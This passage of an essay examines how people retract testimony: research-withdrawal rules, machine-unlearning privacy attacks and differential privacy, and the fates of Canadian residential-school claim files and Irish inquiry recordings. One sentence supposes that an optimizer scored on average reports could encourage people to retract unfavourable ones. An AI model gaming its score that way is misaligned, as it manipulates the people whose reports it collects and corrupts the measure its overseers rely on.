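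Researchers still want to know why participants withdraw. HHS suggests that, where it makes sense to document a withdrawal, the record could include the reasons "if known". The FDA requires drug companies to submit the individual case report of anyone who left a trial because of an adverse event, whether or not the drug is thought to have caused it.

Even an optional question about why people withdrew can expose those who don't answer it. Suppose 100 people leave a study, 60 for practical reasons and 40 because the questions distressed them. If nobody asks why they left, each has a 40% chance of having left because of distress. If the researchers do ask, suppose 90% of those with practical reasons explain, but only 25% of those who were distressed do. Of the 36 people who gave no reason, 30 were distressed, so the probability for each of them rises to 83%. A compulsory question would encourage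 false answers instead, like the ward's mandatory pain question.

European law sometimes requires people to explain why they want their data kept out of a study. If research relies on consent, a person can withdraw it without giving a reason. But researchers can also use personal data on other legal grounds, such as public interest, and people then have to object under Article 21 of the GDPR "on grounds relating to his or her particular situation". A woman who wants to keep her psychiatric records out of such a study may therefore have to reveal more about her health.

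### When other people depend on the data

In the dressing trial, deleting the ratings of patients who reacted badly would leave later patients with a dressing that hurts more. The FDA defends its policy on these grounds, arguing that if participants could remove reports of side effects, the company running the trial might not learn that it needed to change the procedure or warn other participants.

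The FDA also worries that "unscrupulous parties" could improve a trial's results by encouraging selected participants to withdraw their data. An optimizer scored on the average of people's reports would have the same incentive, and each retraction it encouraged would look like a person exercising her right to retract.

This argument strongly supports keeping the ratings in the analysis of whether the dressing is safe, but only weakly supports using them for anything else. HIPAA, the American health privacy law, makes a similar distinction. A participant can revoke in writing her permission to use her health information. According to HHS, researchers may then continue to analyse it only as far as they need to protect the integrity of the study. For FDA-regulated trials, however, HHS considers it necessary to keep and analyse all the data.

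Testimony also describes other people, who may want it erased. The EDPB gives the example of researchers who interview possible victims of domestic violence. The GDPR would normally require them to tell the alleged abusers that they hold data about them, but a legal duty of secrecy prevents this because it could endanger the victims. In another example, researchers studying reports of suspected child abuse do not inform the accused parents, because the parents would then object and make the research impossible. The EDPB accepts this only where it is strictly necessary, and with safeguards such as ethical review.

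Researchers can sometimes satisfy both sides by removing names. The ratings still count, and nobody can easily connect them to the patient. But if she later changes her mind, nobody can find her record to delete it. The Common Rule requires researchers to warn participants if they might remove identifying details from data and share it for future studies without asking again.

Most trials eventually reach a final analysis, after which a withdrawal no longer changes the result. The ward's dosing software has no final analysis and may reuse the stored 8 each time it sets a dose, so a retraction could still prevent many future uses. Deleting the 8 from the file would prevent them only if the software had not already adjusted its predictions to fit it.

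## Deleting a record from a trained model

Machine unlearning is the attempt to undo the adjustments made to a model during training to fit a particular record, such as the patient's 8. The resulting model should be as if its engineers had never used that record.

The usual standard for success is the model that engineers would get by retraining from scratch on everyone else's records. Retraining for every request meets this standard by definition but can take a lot of computation. Since Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang posed the problem in 2015, researchers have mostly looked for ways to reach the same model, or nearly the same one, with less computation. A method called SISA, for example, divides the records into groups, trains a separate model on each group and combines the models' predictions. When someone deletes a record, engineers retrain only the model for that record's group.

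Even perfect retraining can expose the deleted record, because anyone who kept the old model can compare it with the new one. In the dressing trial, two published averages were enough to reveal that the patient who withdrew had entered an 8. Two versions of a model can reveal more, since a model may also depend on details such as her age or treatment.

### Recovering a record from two models

Bertran, Tang and colleagues show how this works for linear regression, one of the simplest kinds of model, in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (2024). Suppose the ward predicts pain from the intensity of a dressing change, which nurses score from −2 (very gentle) to 2 (very rough). Three patients have the (intensity, pain) records (−1, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 6). The software fits a straight line to these records, choosing the slope and intercept that minimize the sum of the squared errors.

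With all three records, the slope is 26/14 and the intercept is 20/14. The third patient then deletes her record, and the software fits a new line to the other two. The new line has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 1.

Let w⁺ be the pair (slope, intercept) with her record and w⁻ the pair without it. Each patient has a rating yᵢ and a vector xᵢ = (intensity, 1), so the line's prediction, intensity × slope + intercept, is xᵢ·w. On the best-fitting line, the errors add up to zero, and so do the errors multiplied by the intensities. In symbols:

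Σ xᵢ(yᵢ − xᵢ·w⁺) = 0, summing over all three patients

Σ xᵢ(yᵢ − xᵢ·w⁻) = 0, summing over the two who remain

Now extend the second sum to all three patients. The two who remain still contribute zero, so the total is the deleted patient's term, x(y − x·w⁻). Subtracting the first equation cancels the ratings on the left-hand side and leaves:

C(w⁺ − w⁻) = (y − x·w⁻) x

Here C is the data matrix, Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ. Its rows are (6, 2) and (2, 3), because the squared intensities add up to 6, the intensities to 2, and there are 3 patients. The right-hand side is the deleted patient's vector multiplied by the gap between her rating and the new line's prediction for her.

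An observer who knows C can recover her whole record from the two models without seeing anyone's rating, since C contains only intensities. The difference between the models is (12/14, 6/14), and multiplying it by C gives (6, 3). The second entry of her vector must be 1, so (6, 3) is 3 × (2, 1), and her intensity was 2. The new line predicts a rating of 3 at that intensity. Her rating was 3 higher, so she entered a 6.

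### What a real attacker has to estimate

Outsiders seldom know C, so Bertran and colleagues assume that the attacker has the parameters of both models and estimates C from a separate public sample of similar people. The sample doesn't have to match the original data in size. If it were twice as large, the product in the example would be about (12, 6), and dividing by the second entry would still give (2, 1). But to work out the rating, the attacker would need to know roughly how many records the model was trained on, because the gap would otherwise come out as 6 instead of 3. The attack also ignores regularisation, a penalty that engineers often add to keep a model's parameters small.

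To test the attack, the researchers deleted one record at a time, retrained the model fully and tried to reconstruct the deleted record. They used income data for three states from the 2018 American Community Survey and three standard collections of small images. They compared the attack with two cruder guesses from the public sample: the average record, and the record whose prediction changed most between the original and retrained models.

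The attack recovered the deleted people's characteristics almost perfectly for linear regression on the income data. It was less exact for models without a simple formula, such as logistic regression, but still usually beat both guesses. The exception was one type of income classifier, on which it did about as well as picking the record whose prediction had changed most.

The regression models did not predict income especially well, and the simplest ones explained only 28 to 31% of its variation. The researchers tried a leading method for telling from a single model who was in its training data, and it did little better than chance. So people in the data were fairly safe from that kind of attack until they asked for their records to be deleted.

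In more complex models, the change in parameters still roughly reflects the deleted record's gradient, the direction in which that record pulled the model. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learn What You Want to Unlearn*, report that this makes deep neural networks vulnerable too. A company that hosts the network from before and after the deletion can reconstruct features of the deleted example, such as what an image looked like. A customer who can only send queries can infer which category the example belonged to. Hu and colleagues tried three defences and judged that all of them reduced the model's usefulness too much.

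Deleting several records together makes reconstruction harder, as with the published averages, because the right-hand side of the equation becomes the sum of the deleted patients' terms.

### Telling whose record has gone

An observer who sees only a model's predictions may still be able to tell whether a particular person has deleted her record. This matters on the ward because retracting a report of pain, like refusing to give one, can itself be evidence about her pain.

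In *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested an attack by someone who already has the person's record and can query the model before and after the deletion. The attacker trains substitute models on similar data, deletes known records from them and notes how their predictions change. The attacker then trains a second program to recognise the changes that follow a deletion.

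Given one deleted record and one that was never in the data, the attack using both versions of a decision tree for predicting income identified the deleted record about 88% of the time. An attack that used only the original model was right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. For a logistic regression on another dataset, the two attacks were right 98% and 49% of the time. But the results depended heavily on the model, and for a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits, the attack using both versions was right only 51% of the time.

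Deleting ten records together from a training set of 5,000 reduced the attack's success on the logistic regression from 97% to 84%. SISA also made the attack less successful, probably because combining several models reduces the effect of any one record. When the researchers published only the model's answer, without its confidence, the attack did about as well as chance, although they note that other attackers have found ways to estimate the confidence from the answers.

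Gao, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning*, gave an easier task to the attacker, who knows that a record has been deleted and has to say which of two it was. Models usually fit the records they trained on better than others, so the attacker picks the record on which the model's error grew more. With linear regression, the attacker was right 99.8% of the time on both datasets tested. With neural networks on the same data, the attacker was right 80% and 72% of the time.

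The attacker may also know everything about a record except the rating. Ward staff often do, since they changed the dressing and know how rough it was. At an intensity of 2, the line fitted with the patient's record predicts 5.14 and the line fitted without it predicts 3. Including her rating raised the prediction only part of the way to that rating, so the rating must be above 5.14. In this example, adding 0.4 times the gap between the predictions to the higher one gives her rating exactly: 5.14 + 0.4 × 2.14 = 6.

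Gao and colleagues used the same method on records of house prices and diabetes progression. Removing one record among several hundred barely moves the line, so they had to multiply the gap by 17.5 for house prices and 30 for diabetes. This reduced the average error by about 67% and 71%, compared with whichever model's own prediction was closer. These were the multiples that worked best, and a real attacker would have to estimate them from similar data.

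Deleting a sentence about someone's experience from a language model's training data can also reveal the sentence. Gao and colleagues trained simple models that predict each word from the one or two words before it. They then deleted a sentence, retrained, and listed every short sequence of words whose probability had fallen. If "the dressing hurt", "dressing hurt more" and "hurt more today" all became less likely, an attacker can join the overlapping sequences into "the dressing hurt more today".

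The training data contained about 42,000 sentences. The attacker recovered the whole deleted sentence in the right order 97% of the time when the model used two preceding words, and 62% of the time when it used only one. Current language models are far more complex, and retraining changes their probabilities for many sequences that were never in the deleted text, so an attacker could not simply list the sequences whose probabilities fell.

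### Requests that depend on earlier releases

A freshly retrained model can leak information about a deleted record, even to an observer who never saw the old model. *Forget Unlearning* (Chourasia and Shah, 2023) shows that this can happen when people decide whether to delete their data after seeing what an earlier model revealed.

Their example uses a model that adds up three numbers. On the ward, these might be changes in pain since yesterday. Two patients report −2 and 2, and the observer wants to know whether the third reported −1 or 1. The ward announces the total to its patients. If it is negative, everyone whose pain fell deletes their report. Otherwise, everyone whose pain rose deletes theirs.

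If the third patient reported −1, the total is −1, so the −2 and the −1 disappear and the new total is 2. If she reported 1, the total is 1, so the 1 and the 2 disappear and the new total is −2. In both cases she has deleted her report and the ward has correctly recalculated the total without it. But an observer who knows how the patients react can tell from the new total alone what she reported.

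Chourasia and Shah also describe a more realistic case. Suppose someone shows that a model reveals one man's presence in its training data, and other members of his minority group ask to have their records deleted. If the next model's training data includes noticeably few members of that group, an observer may be able to guess that he belonged to it, even though his own record has been deleted.

They also warn about methods that store partial calculations to speed up later deletions. These stored results can still depend on a deleted record, and information about it can leak gradually over many later releases.

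Chourasia and Shah therefore reject retraining as the standard. They require the released model to look like one that does not depend on the deleted record at all, and the system to keep no hidden results that earlier deletions may have influenced. They prove that when people react to earlier releases, a system can protect deleted records only if it also protects the records still in use, because other people's decisions to delete their own records may carry information about those records.

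### Harm to the people who remain

Deleting one person's record can expose someone who did not request a deletion. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, explain this with the median, the middle value in a list. Suppose five patients gave ratings of 1, 3, 4, 7 and 9, and the ward publishes the median, 4. When the patient who entered the 9 deletes it, four ratings remain. If the ward uses the lower of the two middle values, the new median is 3. Publishing it reveals that one of the remaining patients entered a 3, which the first median did not reveal.

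Cohen and colleagues describe a task that a system can perform once with strong privacy for everyone. Under perfect retraining, however, an attacker who controls a few of the records can reconstruct almost all the others by deleting his own. The number of records he needs to control can grow as slowly as one likes as the dataset gets larger. This result answers the possible objection that an exact median isn't private anyway, since it is always somebody's rating.

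The task was designed to let an attacker use deletions to recover other people's records. The attacker's own records are dummies, and their number determines which questions the system must answer about everyone else's data. Each time he deletes some, the system must answer a new set. Each set of answers reveals little, but together they let him work out nearly every record.

They also simulated a more ordinary task, in which a program divides points on a line into two clusters and publishes the average of each. An attacker can delete his own points to shift the clusters until someone else's point moves from one to the other. The change in the averages then reveals that point's exact value. This happened several times in the simulations.

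The danger seems smaller without an attacker who plants and deletes records strategically. Chen and colleagues found that after a single deletion, their attack on the remaining records was right less than 60% of the time. Hospitals know who their patients are, so few people could plant dummy ratings on a ward. Dummy ratings would be harder to keep out of an optimizer that collected reports from millions of people online.

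Cohen and colleagues propose a standard called undeleted-safe. An observer who has only the first release and the deleted records must be able to produce a convincing imitation of all the later releases. If he can, he learns nothing more from the later releases about the people who remain. An exact total meets this standard, because he can subtract each deleted rating himself. The exact median fails it, because he cannot work out from the first median of 4 and the deleted 9 that the next value down is 3.

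The standard does not protect the person who leaves. Suppose the ward publishes a total of 83 for its patients' ratings, with some random noise included, and then subtracts each deleted rating exactly. When one patient has her rating deleted, the total drops to 75. The noise still protects everyone else, but the drop reveals that she entered an 8. Cohen and colleagues accept this because they think she should be free to take an informed risk. A system could also meet the standard by ignoring every request to delete, so the standard would not give anyone a right to retract, though it is a useful additional safeguard for other patients.

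In 2020, Sanjam Garg, Shafi Goldwasser and Prashant Vasudevan proposed a stricter standard, under which outsiders must see almost the same thing as they would if the patient had never contributed. Cohen and colleagues consider this too restrictive because it rules out exact totals and even public noticeboards from which people can remove their own messages. That is a serious objection to using the standard everywhere, but a ward has little need to publish exact totals of pain ratings.

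### Limiting the effect of each record

The main way to meet such a strict standard is differential privacy, the limit on each record's influence that Richter and Kusner used to protect whistleblowers. The system adds randomness, and its outputs must satisfy:

P(M(D) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ O) + δ

Here M is the procedure that produces the release, O is any set of possible outputs, and D and D′ are any two datasets that differ in one person's record. A smaller ε gives more protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure. If δ is zero, one person's record can change an observer's odds about that person by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.11, so if an observer thought a patient had a 20% chance of being distressed, her record could raise that estimate to at most about 22%.

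The ward can achieve this for an average by adding random noise. If 1,000 patients give ratings from 0 to 10, changing one rating moves the average by at most 0.01. The noise must then have an average size of 0.01/ε, which is 0.1 when ε is 0.1. The published average would still be useful. In a trial with 20 patients, one rating can move the average by 0.5, so with the same ε the noise would have an average size of 5, half the scale.

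Each new release weakens the guarantee. If the ward recalculates after every deletion and adds fresh noise each time, the limits multiply, so k releases allow a factor of up to e^(kε). After 50 releases at ε = 0.1, the limit is e⁵, or about 148, and the observer's estimate could in principle rise from 20% to 97%. To keep the overall ε at 0.1 across 50 releases, the ward would have to use 0.002 for each one. The average noise would then be 5 points even with 1,000 patients.

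Retraining after every request gradually weakens the privacy of patients who stay and made no request. Their data has affected all 50 releases, whereas the data of someone who leaves after the first has affected only that one, unless her report influenced other people's requests. This loss of privacy is another reason for the ward to handle requests in groups.

Better methods plan the noise across all the releases. For running totals, one algorithm needs far less noise than starting afresh each time. Cohen and colleagues point out, however, that its error must still grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of deletions. For some other tasks, a system can answer accurately once but cannot keep doing so privately as the data change.

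Chen and colleagues tested differential privacy against their attack on logistic regression, which had succeeded about 97% of the time. The attack's success rate fell to about 52% with ε = 4.64 and to about 50% with ε = 0.7. At ε = 4.64, however, the formula still allows a factor of about 104, enough to raise an estimate from 20% to 96%, so the guarantee does not rule out a better attack. At ε = 0.7, the factor is about 2, which could raise the same estimate to at most about 33%.

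Stronger guarantees also make models less accurate. For a broad class of simple models, Chourasia and Shah prove that their method keeps the additional error on the training data within a limit roughly proportional to d/(εn²), where d is the number of parameters, n is the number of records and ε comes from a closely related version of the guarantee. Halving ε doubles this limit, and having 20 records instead of 1,000 multiplies it by 2,500. Differential privacy therefore reduces accuracy most for small groups, such as patients with a rare kind of burn, whose members are also the easiest to recognise.

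### An operator that has read the report

In its usual form, differential privacy protects people from outsiders. The operator collects accurate reports and adds noise only to what it releases. But an optimizer would be the operator, and the patient may want to retract her report of 8 so that the optimizer no longer has that information.

The operator is also better placed than anyone else to reverse a deletion. It has both versions of the model and can calculate C from its own records instead of estimating it from a public sample. As long as it keeps a copy of the old model, it can reconstruct the deleted rating. Unlearning would therefore have to cover old models, backups and logs as well as the model in use, and it would be hard for outsiders to check that no copy remained.

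Some definitions of deletion also cover what the operator holds. Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan's standard requires that the system's internal state also be almost the same as if the patient had never contributed. Gao and colleagues explain that this would protect her if a court later forced the operator to hand over everything it held.

Deletion-as-control, another standard, proposed by Cohen and other colleagues in 2023, compares the operator's state with what it would have been if the operator had never received the patient's report but everyone else had behaved as though it had. This is more practical, since a hospital can't undo what its nurses did in the meantime. But if a nurse gave the patient a larger dose because of the 8 and entered the dose in the patient's chart, the operator may keep the chart after the patient retracts the rating and can infer from the dose that her pain was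 severe.

Engineers could go further and restore an optimizer to a copy saved on Tuesday, before she entered the 8. They can't do this to a nurse. But the restored copy would also lack everything the optimizer had learned from other patients since Tuesday, and it could make the same inference as soon as it read her chart.

The only way to be sure the operator doesn't know a patient's report is never to send the operator an accurate one. Suppose the tablet asks whether the dressing change was distressing, and sends the patient's true answer with probability 3/4 and the opposite answer with probability 1/4. This satisfies differential privacy with ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, even against the operator. If the ward receives a "yes", the probability that she was distressed rises from 20% to only 43%.

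The ward could still learn about its patients as a group. Among 1,000 patients, of whom 200 are distressed, it would expect 350 yeses. Since it knows how often the tablet reverses an answer, it could estimate the true share, 20%, with a typical error of about 3 percentage points. But 57% of the yeses would come from patients who were not distressed, so a nurse could not use them to decide who needed a stronger painkiller. A patient who wants her pain treated has to tell someone how bad it is. If she later retracts her rating, she has to rely on a rule about what that person may do with it.

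## Survivors' testimony held by the state in Canada and Ireland

In Canada and Ireland, people who told official bodies about abuse and mistreatment have for years depended on rules about what others may do with their accounts. A Canadian court ordered the destruction of tens of thousands of files to keep a promise of confidentiality. An Irish inquiry deleted its recordings of about 550 witnesses, and some witnesses objected that it had no right to do so.

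### The promise in Canada

From the 1860s to the 1990s, Canada required more than 150,000 First Nations, Inuit and Métis children to attend residential schools, which churches ran and the federal government funded. Thousands suffered physical, emotional or sexual abuse there. Survivors sued, and under a 2006 settlement more than 38,000 of them claimed compensation through the Independent Assessment Process (IAP), a private alternative to a trial.

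Each claimant wrote a first-person account of the abuse. If the claim didn't settle at that stage, an adjudicator questioned her at a private hearing, where everyone signed a confidentiality agreement. Compensation depended on points awarded for the acts and lasting harm she could establish, so a claimant who left out the worst part might receive less. Her file could include the account, a transcript, an audio recording, medical reports and the decision.

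The same settlement created the Truth and Reconciliation Commission to compile a public history of the schools. The commission argued that the IAP files were government records and belonged in an archive, and the federal government broadly agreed. The Chief Adjudicator, who oversaw the IAP, wanted the files destroyed after a period in which claimants could choose to save their own. So did the Assembly of First Nations, a group of lawyers for former pupils, and several Catholic organisations.

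In *Canada (Attorney General) v. Fontaine* (2017), the Supreme Court of Canada unanimously upheld an Ontario judge's order to destroy the files after 15 years, except those that claimants choose to preserve. The deadline is 19 September 2027.

The Court relied on what people had understood when they testified. Claimants said they would not have taken part without complete confidentiality, and church representatives gave similar evidence about their own organisations. Larry Philip Fontaine, who led the Assembly of First Nations during the negotiations, was especially worried about cases in which one pupil had accused another. About 32% of claims included such an allegation, often against someone from the claimant's own community. Fontaine argued that sealing the files for a hundred years would only pass the harm on to the descendants of both pupils.

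Canada's ordinary archive rules would have protected claimants less than the promise did. Under the Privacy Act, protection ends 20 years after a person's death, and officials may release personal information for research before then. People can also ask to see what others have said about them, which might have let an alleged abuser obtain an accuser's statement. The Court concluded that archiving the files without consent would leave private experiences "conscripted to serve the cause of public education".

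Justice Sharpe had disagreed in the Ontario Court of Appeal. He thought that the files were government records, and that adjudicators had no power to promise claimants that Canadian law would not apply to them. Claimants had also received mixed messages, because the official guide to the application form said that the government kept such information in the National Archives for 30 years and that only the National Archivist could destroy government records. The Supreme Court gave the guide no weight, because it was not part of the settlement and its privacy wording apparently came from an older scheme. This reasoning is good on what the contract meant but weaker on what claimants expected, since the guide was meant to help them fill in the form.

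If a claimant does nothing, her file is destroyed, which also protects the people she accused. Several Catholic organisations wanted more protection and argued that a claimant could not archive her file without their consent. The Court of Appeal rejected this and left the decision to the claimant alone, because a veto would have taken away survivors' control over their own accounts.

### Claimants who never choose

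According to the National Centre for Truth and Reconciliation's *IAP/ADR Records*, a claimant can get a copy of her file, send it to the centre's archive, do both, or do nothing. If she does nothing, the file stays confidential until it is destroyed. A pamphlet from the centre (2022) adds that if she dies or becomes unable to decide, nobody else can choose for her.

Relatives may have their own reasons for wanting a file. The journalist Connie Walker learned only years into adulthood that a priest had sexually abused her late father at a residential school. In *Who is protected by the destruction of Indian Residential School records?*, Walker (2026) recalls him as angry and violent and says the discovery made her want to understand him. A daughter in Canada can't preserve her dead father's testimony on his behalf, just as a daughter in Iceland could not remove her dead father's medical records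 from a database on his behalf.

The Supreme Court recognised that some claimants had died before anyone offered them the choice. It accepted that destroying their files might go against their wishes, but called this "a lesser injustice" than disclosing files that most claimants had expected to stay private.

Very few living claimants have chosen to preserve their records. In late November 2026, *Feds launch new IAP notice program* (Walker, 2026) put the number at 109, about 3 in every 1,000 claimants, without giving a source. It also quoted the national centre as saying it had received fewer than 100 files.

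This could be what most claimants want. In *Survivors can choose keep or destroy residential school adjudication records*, Kathleen Keating, an adjudicator who presided over more than 500 hearings, says everyone who spoke to her would want their records destroyed, though some may have changed their minds since. But uptake would also be low if few claimants knew about the choice, and many probably don't know about it.

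Walker (2026), in *Only 34 Survivors received letters about Residential School record destruction*, describes the Chief Adjudicator's publicity programme. In 2019 it ran radio and television advertisements over four weeks, placed newspaper notices, and posted information packs to 1,200 organisations. Only 34 claimants, all living outside Canada, received letters. The organisers did not write to claimants in Canada because of concerns about privacy, since a letter about IAP files would reveal that the recipient had made a claim of abuse if someone else opened it.

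Ingrid Söchting, a psychologist whom the Chief Adjudicator consulted, had recommended that survivors be offered the choice in person. She warned that a pre-stamped envelope with a form to sign could remind them of past coercion over land claims and treaties. The organisers had planned more than 50 community gatherings but dropped them because of the cost and because attending one could have identified someone as a claimant. Protecting claimants' identities thus made it harder to tell them that they could save their testimony.

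### What silence tells the archive

The low uptake cannot show which explanation is right. If 0.3% of claimants want to preserve their files, and all of them know how and do so, the archive receives 3 files from every 1,000 claimants. It receives the same number if 30% want to preserve their files but only 1% of those learn about the option and act on it.

In the second case, of every 1,000 files, the default destroys 297 that claimants would have wanted to keep. If people responded at the same rate, preserving everything by default would lead to more mistakes. Only 7 of the 700 claimants who wanted destruction would ask for it, so the archive would keep 693 files against the claimants' wishes.

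If unwanted disclosure and unwanted destruction are equally bad, the better default is the one most silent claimants would choose. The Court considered unwanted disclosure worse. If it is twice as bad, destruction is the better default as long as fewer than two-thirds of silent claimants want preservation. On these assumptions, the Court's choice looks reasonable even if a substantial minority of them would disagree with it.

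The calculation assumes, however, that preserving a file does as much harm as disclosing it. An archive could keep unclaimed files sealed while officials tried harder to reach their owners, and could still destroy the files later, but nobody can restore a file once it is destroyed. But each extra year would prolong the risk of a leak and delay what claimants believed they had agreed to. Waiting would also do nothing for those who die in the meantime. According to Laura Arndt of the Survivors Secretariat, which helps people preserve their accounts, many of those involved are in their seventies, eighties and nineties.

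A default also determines which people reveal something by choosing. In Canada, a claimant who wants her file destroyed does nothing, so nobody can tell her apart from someone who didn't know there was a choice. If preservation were the default, she would have to request destruction, and officials would have a list of everyone who had done so. Observers might guess that those people had the most painful accounts, or had accused someone they still saw. Under the present rule, only people who are willing to share their accounts or want a copy have to identify themselves. This is a strong privacy argument for destruction as the default, but the rule protects privacy by treating people who were never properly asked the same as people who decided.

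### The last year before the deadline

*Clock ticks down on destruction of records documenting residential school abuses* (McLeod, 2026) reports that a private company is due to destroy the files. Carey Newman, an artist who built a memorial from objects recovered from the schools, hopes that legislation can save them. Tommi Hill of Anishinabek Mukwa Dodem started a petition asking the government to preserve all records of the schools, and the Chiefs of Ontario have encouraged people to support it, according to Utoo Radio's *Indigenous-led Petition Seeks to Preserve Records* (2026). The National Centre for Truth and Reconciliation has no power to change the destruction order.

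In November 2026 the federal government announced another notice programme, with radio and online advertisements and information packs for First Nations communities and friendship centres. Walker, who helps run a project to preserve records from the schools, points out that the programme again includes no direct contact with claimants. She is an advocate in this dispute, but the government's own plans support her criticism. Advertisements can inform claimants about the choice without exposing them, but the government can't tell from them who has heard about it, so the silence of those who don't respond will be no easier to interpret next September.

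### The Irish recordings

Ireland's Commission of Investigation into Mother and Baby Homes, set up in 2015, examined 18 institutions where unmarried women had been sent to give birth. About 550 people gave personal accounts to its Confidential Committee. IrishCentral's *Mother and baby home audio testimonies may exist* quotes the minister for children, Roderic O'Gorman, as saying that 549 had agreed to be recorded. The Commission had deleted the audio by the time it published its final report in January 2021.

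According to the Government of Ireland's *Statement on Mother and Baby Homes Confidential Committee audio recordings*, the Commission explained that it made the recordings only as a memory aid, to ensure that its written account of each interview was accurate. In its final report, the Commission said that witnesses had known in advance that it would destroy the recordings. BBC News' *Mother-and-baby homes* reports that some witnesses dispute this. The Canadian courts found that claimants had relied on a promise of confidentiality, but in Ireland the Commission and these witnesses disagreed about what the Commission had told them.

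Even a witness who had accepted the deletion of her recording might have changed her mind once she read the report. Several witnesses said that the report misrepresented what they had told the Commission. The Commission also suggested that some evidence was "contaminated", probably by meetings with other former residents and inaccurate media coverage. By deleting the recordings, the Commission removed the best evidence a witness could have used to show that it had misunderstood her.

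The deletion may also have been unlawful. In the Irish parliament, Jennifer Whitmore of the Social Democrats cited a section of the Commissions of Investigation Act 2004 that covers all evidence a commission receives, according to BreakingNews.ie's *Mother and baby homes government seeks advice on deletion of witness testimony*. In a letter of 21 January, the Data Protection Commission (2021), Ireland's privacy regulator, asked the inquiry for its legal basis under the GDPR.

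The regulator also wanted witnesses to be able to see their own evidence. In *Letter from Data Protection Commissioner to Minister OGorman 21 01 2021*, Dixon (2021) asked whether the minister would apply to the High Court to lift a duty of confidentiality. The duty protected witnesses from other readers, but it also made it harder for them to check what the state had recorded about them.

The Commission at first said nobody could recover the recordings. In late February it retrieved backup tapes from off-site storage, and an IT expert confirmed from a random sample that the audio was accessible. The Irish Times' *Deleted testimony from mother and baby home survivors can be recovered* reports that the Commission still favoured destroying the tapes, for "legal and moral reasons".

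A forgotten backup in Canada would break the promise that claimants relied on, while one in Ireland rescued evidence that witnesses wanted. Objecting to the first and welcoming the second are both consistent with the principle that the person who gave an account should decide whether anyone keeps it. People in Ireland objected to the deletion because the Commission had made that decision itself. The Canadian order treats deletion as a right, but it also makes the decision for any claimant who doesn't know she has a choice.

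A 2020 law let Irish witnesses who wanted to remain anonymous have all their personal data removed from their evidence before the Commission handed its archive to the minister. About 80 asked for this, according to MerrionStreet.ie, the government's news service. A letter from the Data Protection Commission (2021) records that the Commission planned to identify these witnesses by number in a spreadsheet of all 550 witnesses, so that their details could be removed from the audio. As with UK Biobank's lists of people who have withdrawn, officials had to know which witnesses wanted anonymity before they could protect them.

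In both countries, most people made no request and got the default outcome. About 85% of the Irish witnesses did not ask for redaction, and about 99.7% of the Canadian claimants have not asked for preservation. If silence were treated as consent, this would mean that most of the Irish witnesses wanted to stay identifiable in the archive and almost all the Canadians wanted their files destroyed. Some of that difference may be real, since the two groups testified under different conditions and had different choices to make.

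### Correcting a report that someone else wrote

When the Commission dissolved on 28 February 2021, the children's department became legally responsible for the archive and for answering people's requests to see their data, as it explains in *Transfer of records from the Mother and Baby Homes Commission of Investigation*. The department believed the archive might refer to 120,000 people. In BreakingNews.ie's *'High risks' in taking over mother and baby homes archive*, Helen Dixon, the head of the regulator, warns that witnesses accused some of these people, who have rights too.

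Access could let a witness compare her recording with the Commission's written account, but it could not change the published report. Before publication, the 2004 Act requires a commission to send the relevant part of its draft to anyone identifiable from it, and that person can then ask for changes or apply to a court.

In December 2021 the state settled High Court cases that eight survivors had brought. Mary Harney and Philomena Lee, the subject of the film *Philomena*, brought the lead cases. The court declared that the Commission had breached its duty by not showing the women the draft report. The state also agreed to publish, alongside the report, an acknowledgement that the women did not accept certain paragraphs as a true and full reflection of their evidence, but the paragraphs remained unchanged.

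O'Gorman had also proposed that an independent expert re-examine the testimony. The government later dropped this plan in favour of letting survivors record new accounts for a planned national centre. Like the settlement, this would add a second version without replacing the first.

Data protection law also sometimes lets people add to a record without changing what it already says. The GDPR gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected and to complete a record by adding a statement. Under Canada's Privacy Act, a person whose request for a correction fails can have a note of the request attached to the record.

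When a person revises her own account, adding an amendment is usually better than replacing the original. If the burns patient's 5 overwrote her 8, nobody could later find out that she changed it a minute after learning from the tablet what most patients enter. Keeping both numbers makes this kind of manipulation easier to detect. But it also lets staff see that she changed her mind and perhaps guess why, and some may still believe the 8. The ward could reduce these problems by having the dosing software use only the 5 and sealing the 8 so that only someone investigating a complaint could open it.

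The case for replacement is stronger in Ireland, because the women were objecting to a summary the Commission had written, not revising their own words. Correcting the summary would destroy none of their testimony, and historians could still consult an archived copy of the 2021 text. A note beside the report makes readers choose between two versions without hearing the recordings that could settle the matter. The note also covers only the eight women who went to court.

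On the other hand, an inquiry could not reach conclusions if every witness could rewrite its findings, and the people whom witnesses had accused would demand the same power. It would be reasonable to correct the report wherever the recording shows that it misstates what a witness said, but only to add her objection where she disagrees with the Commission's conclusions. Correcting misstatements this way requires that someone has kept the recording.

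### What survives for everyone else

The majority in the Ontario Court of Appeal thought the history of the schools would survive in the accounts people chose to give the Truth and Reconciliation Commission. The general history will, but the people who spoke publicly may differ from those who would testify only in private, so the archive could lose the experiences survivors found hardest to talk about. Some statistics will remain, such as the share of claims that accused another pupil (32%), but nobody will be able to check them against the files.

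Darlene LaForme, who attended the Mohawk Institute in Ontario, says in CityNews' *TMU research group working to preserve accounts of residential school survivors* (2026) that she doesn't care whether her own account is saved. But she thinks some accounts should be, because otherwise there will be no proof of what happened. An archive cannot easily act on this wish if each survivor decides only about their own file. If every survivor left preservation to the others, the archive would receive nothing, even though they all wanted it to exist.

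Arndt thinks the testimony could also help people searching for children who never came home from the schools. The files claimants have saved may have limited use for this, because the National Centre for Truth and Reconciliation blocks out information that identifies anyone else. A claimant can consent to releasing her own story, but not the story of another child who appears in it.

Walker's project avoids part of the conflict by collecting courthouse records of the lawsuits that many survivors filed before the settlement. It then works with survivors of each school to decide how to use them. These records do not come from the IAP hearings, so preserving them does not break the promise of confidentiality given to survivors in the IAP. But they cannot replace the accounts of people who came forward only because the hearings were private.

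## Witnesses who take back their accounts under pressure

Keeping both of a witness's accounts shows that she changed her story, but not whether someone else got her to. In a criminal case, the accused often has the most to gain from a change, and he may be her partner or father. Lawyers call taking back an accusation a recantation. The witness may withdraw the accusation entirely or replace it with a milder account, and in either case the court hears the change from her.

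### Seventeen couples on a recorded line

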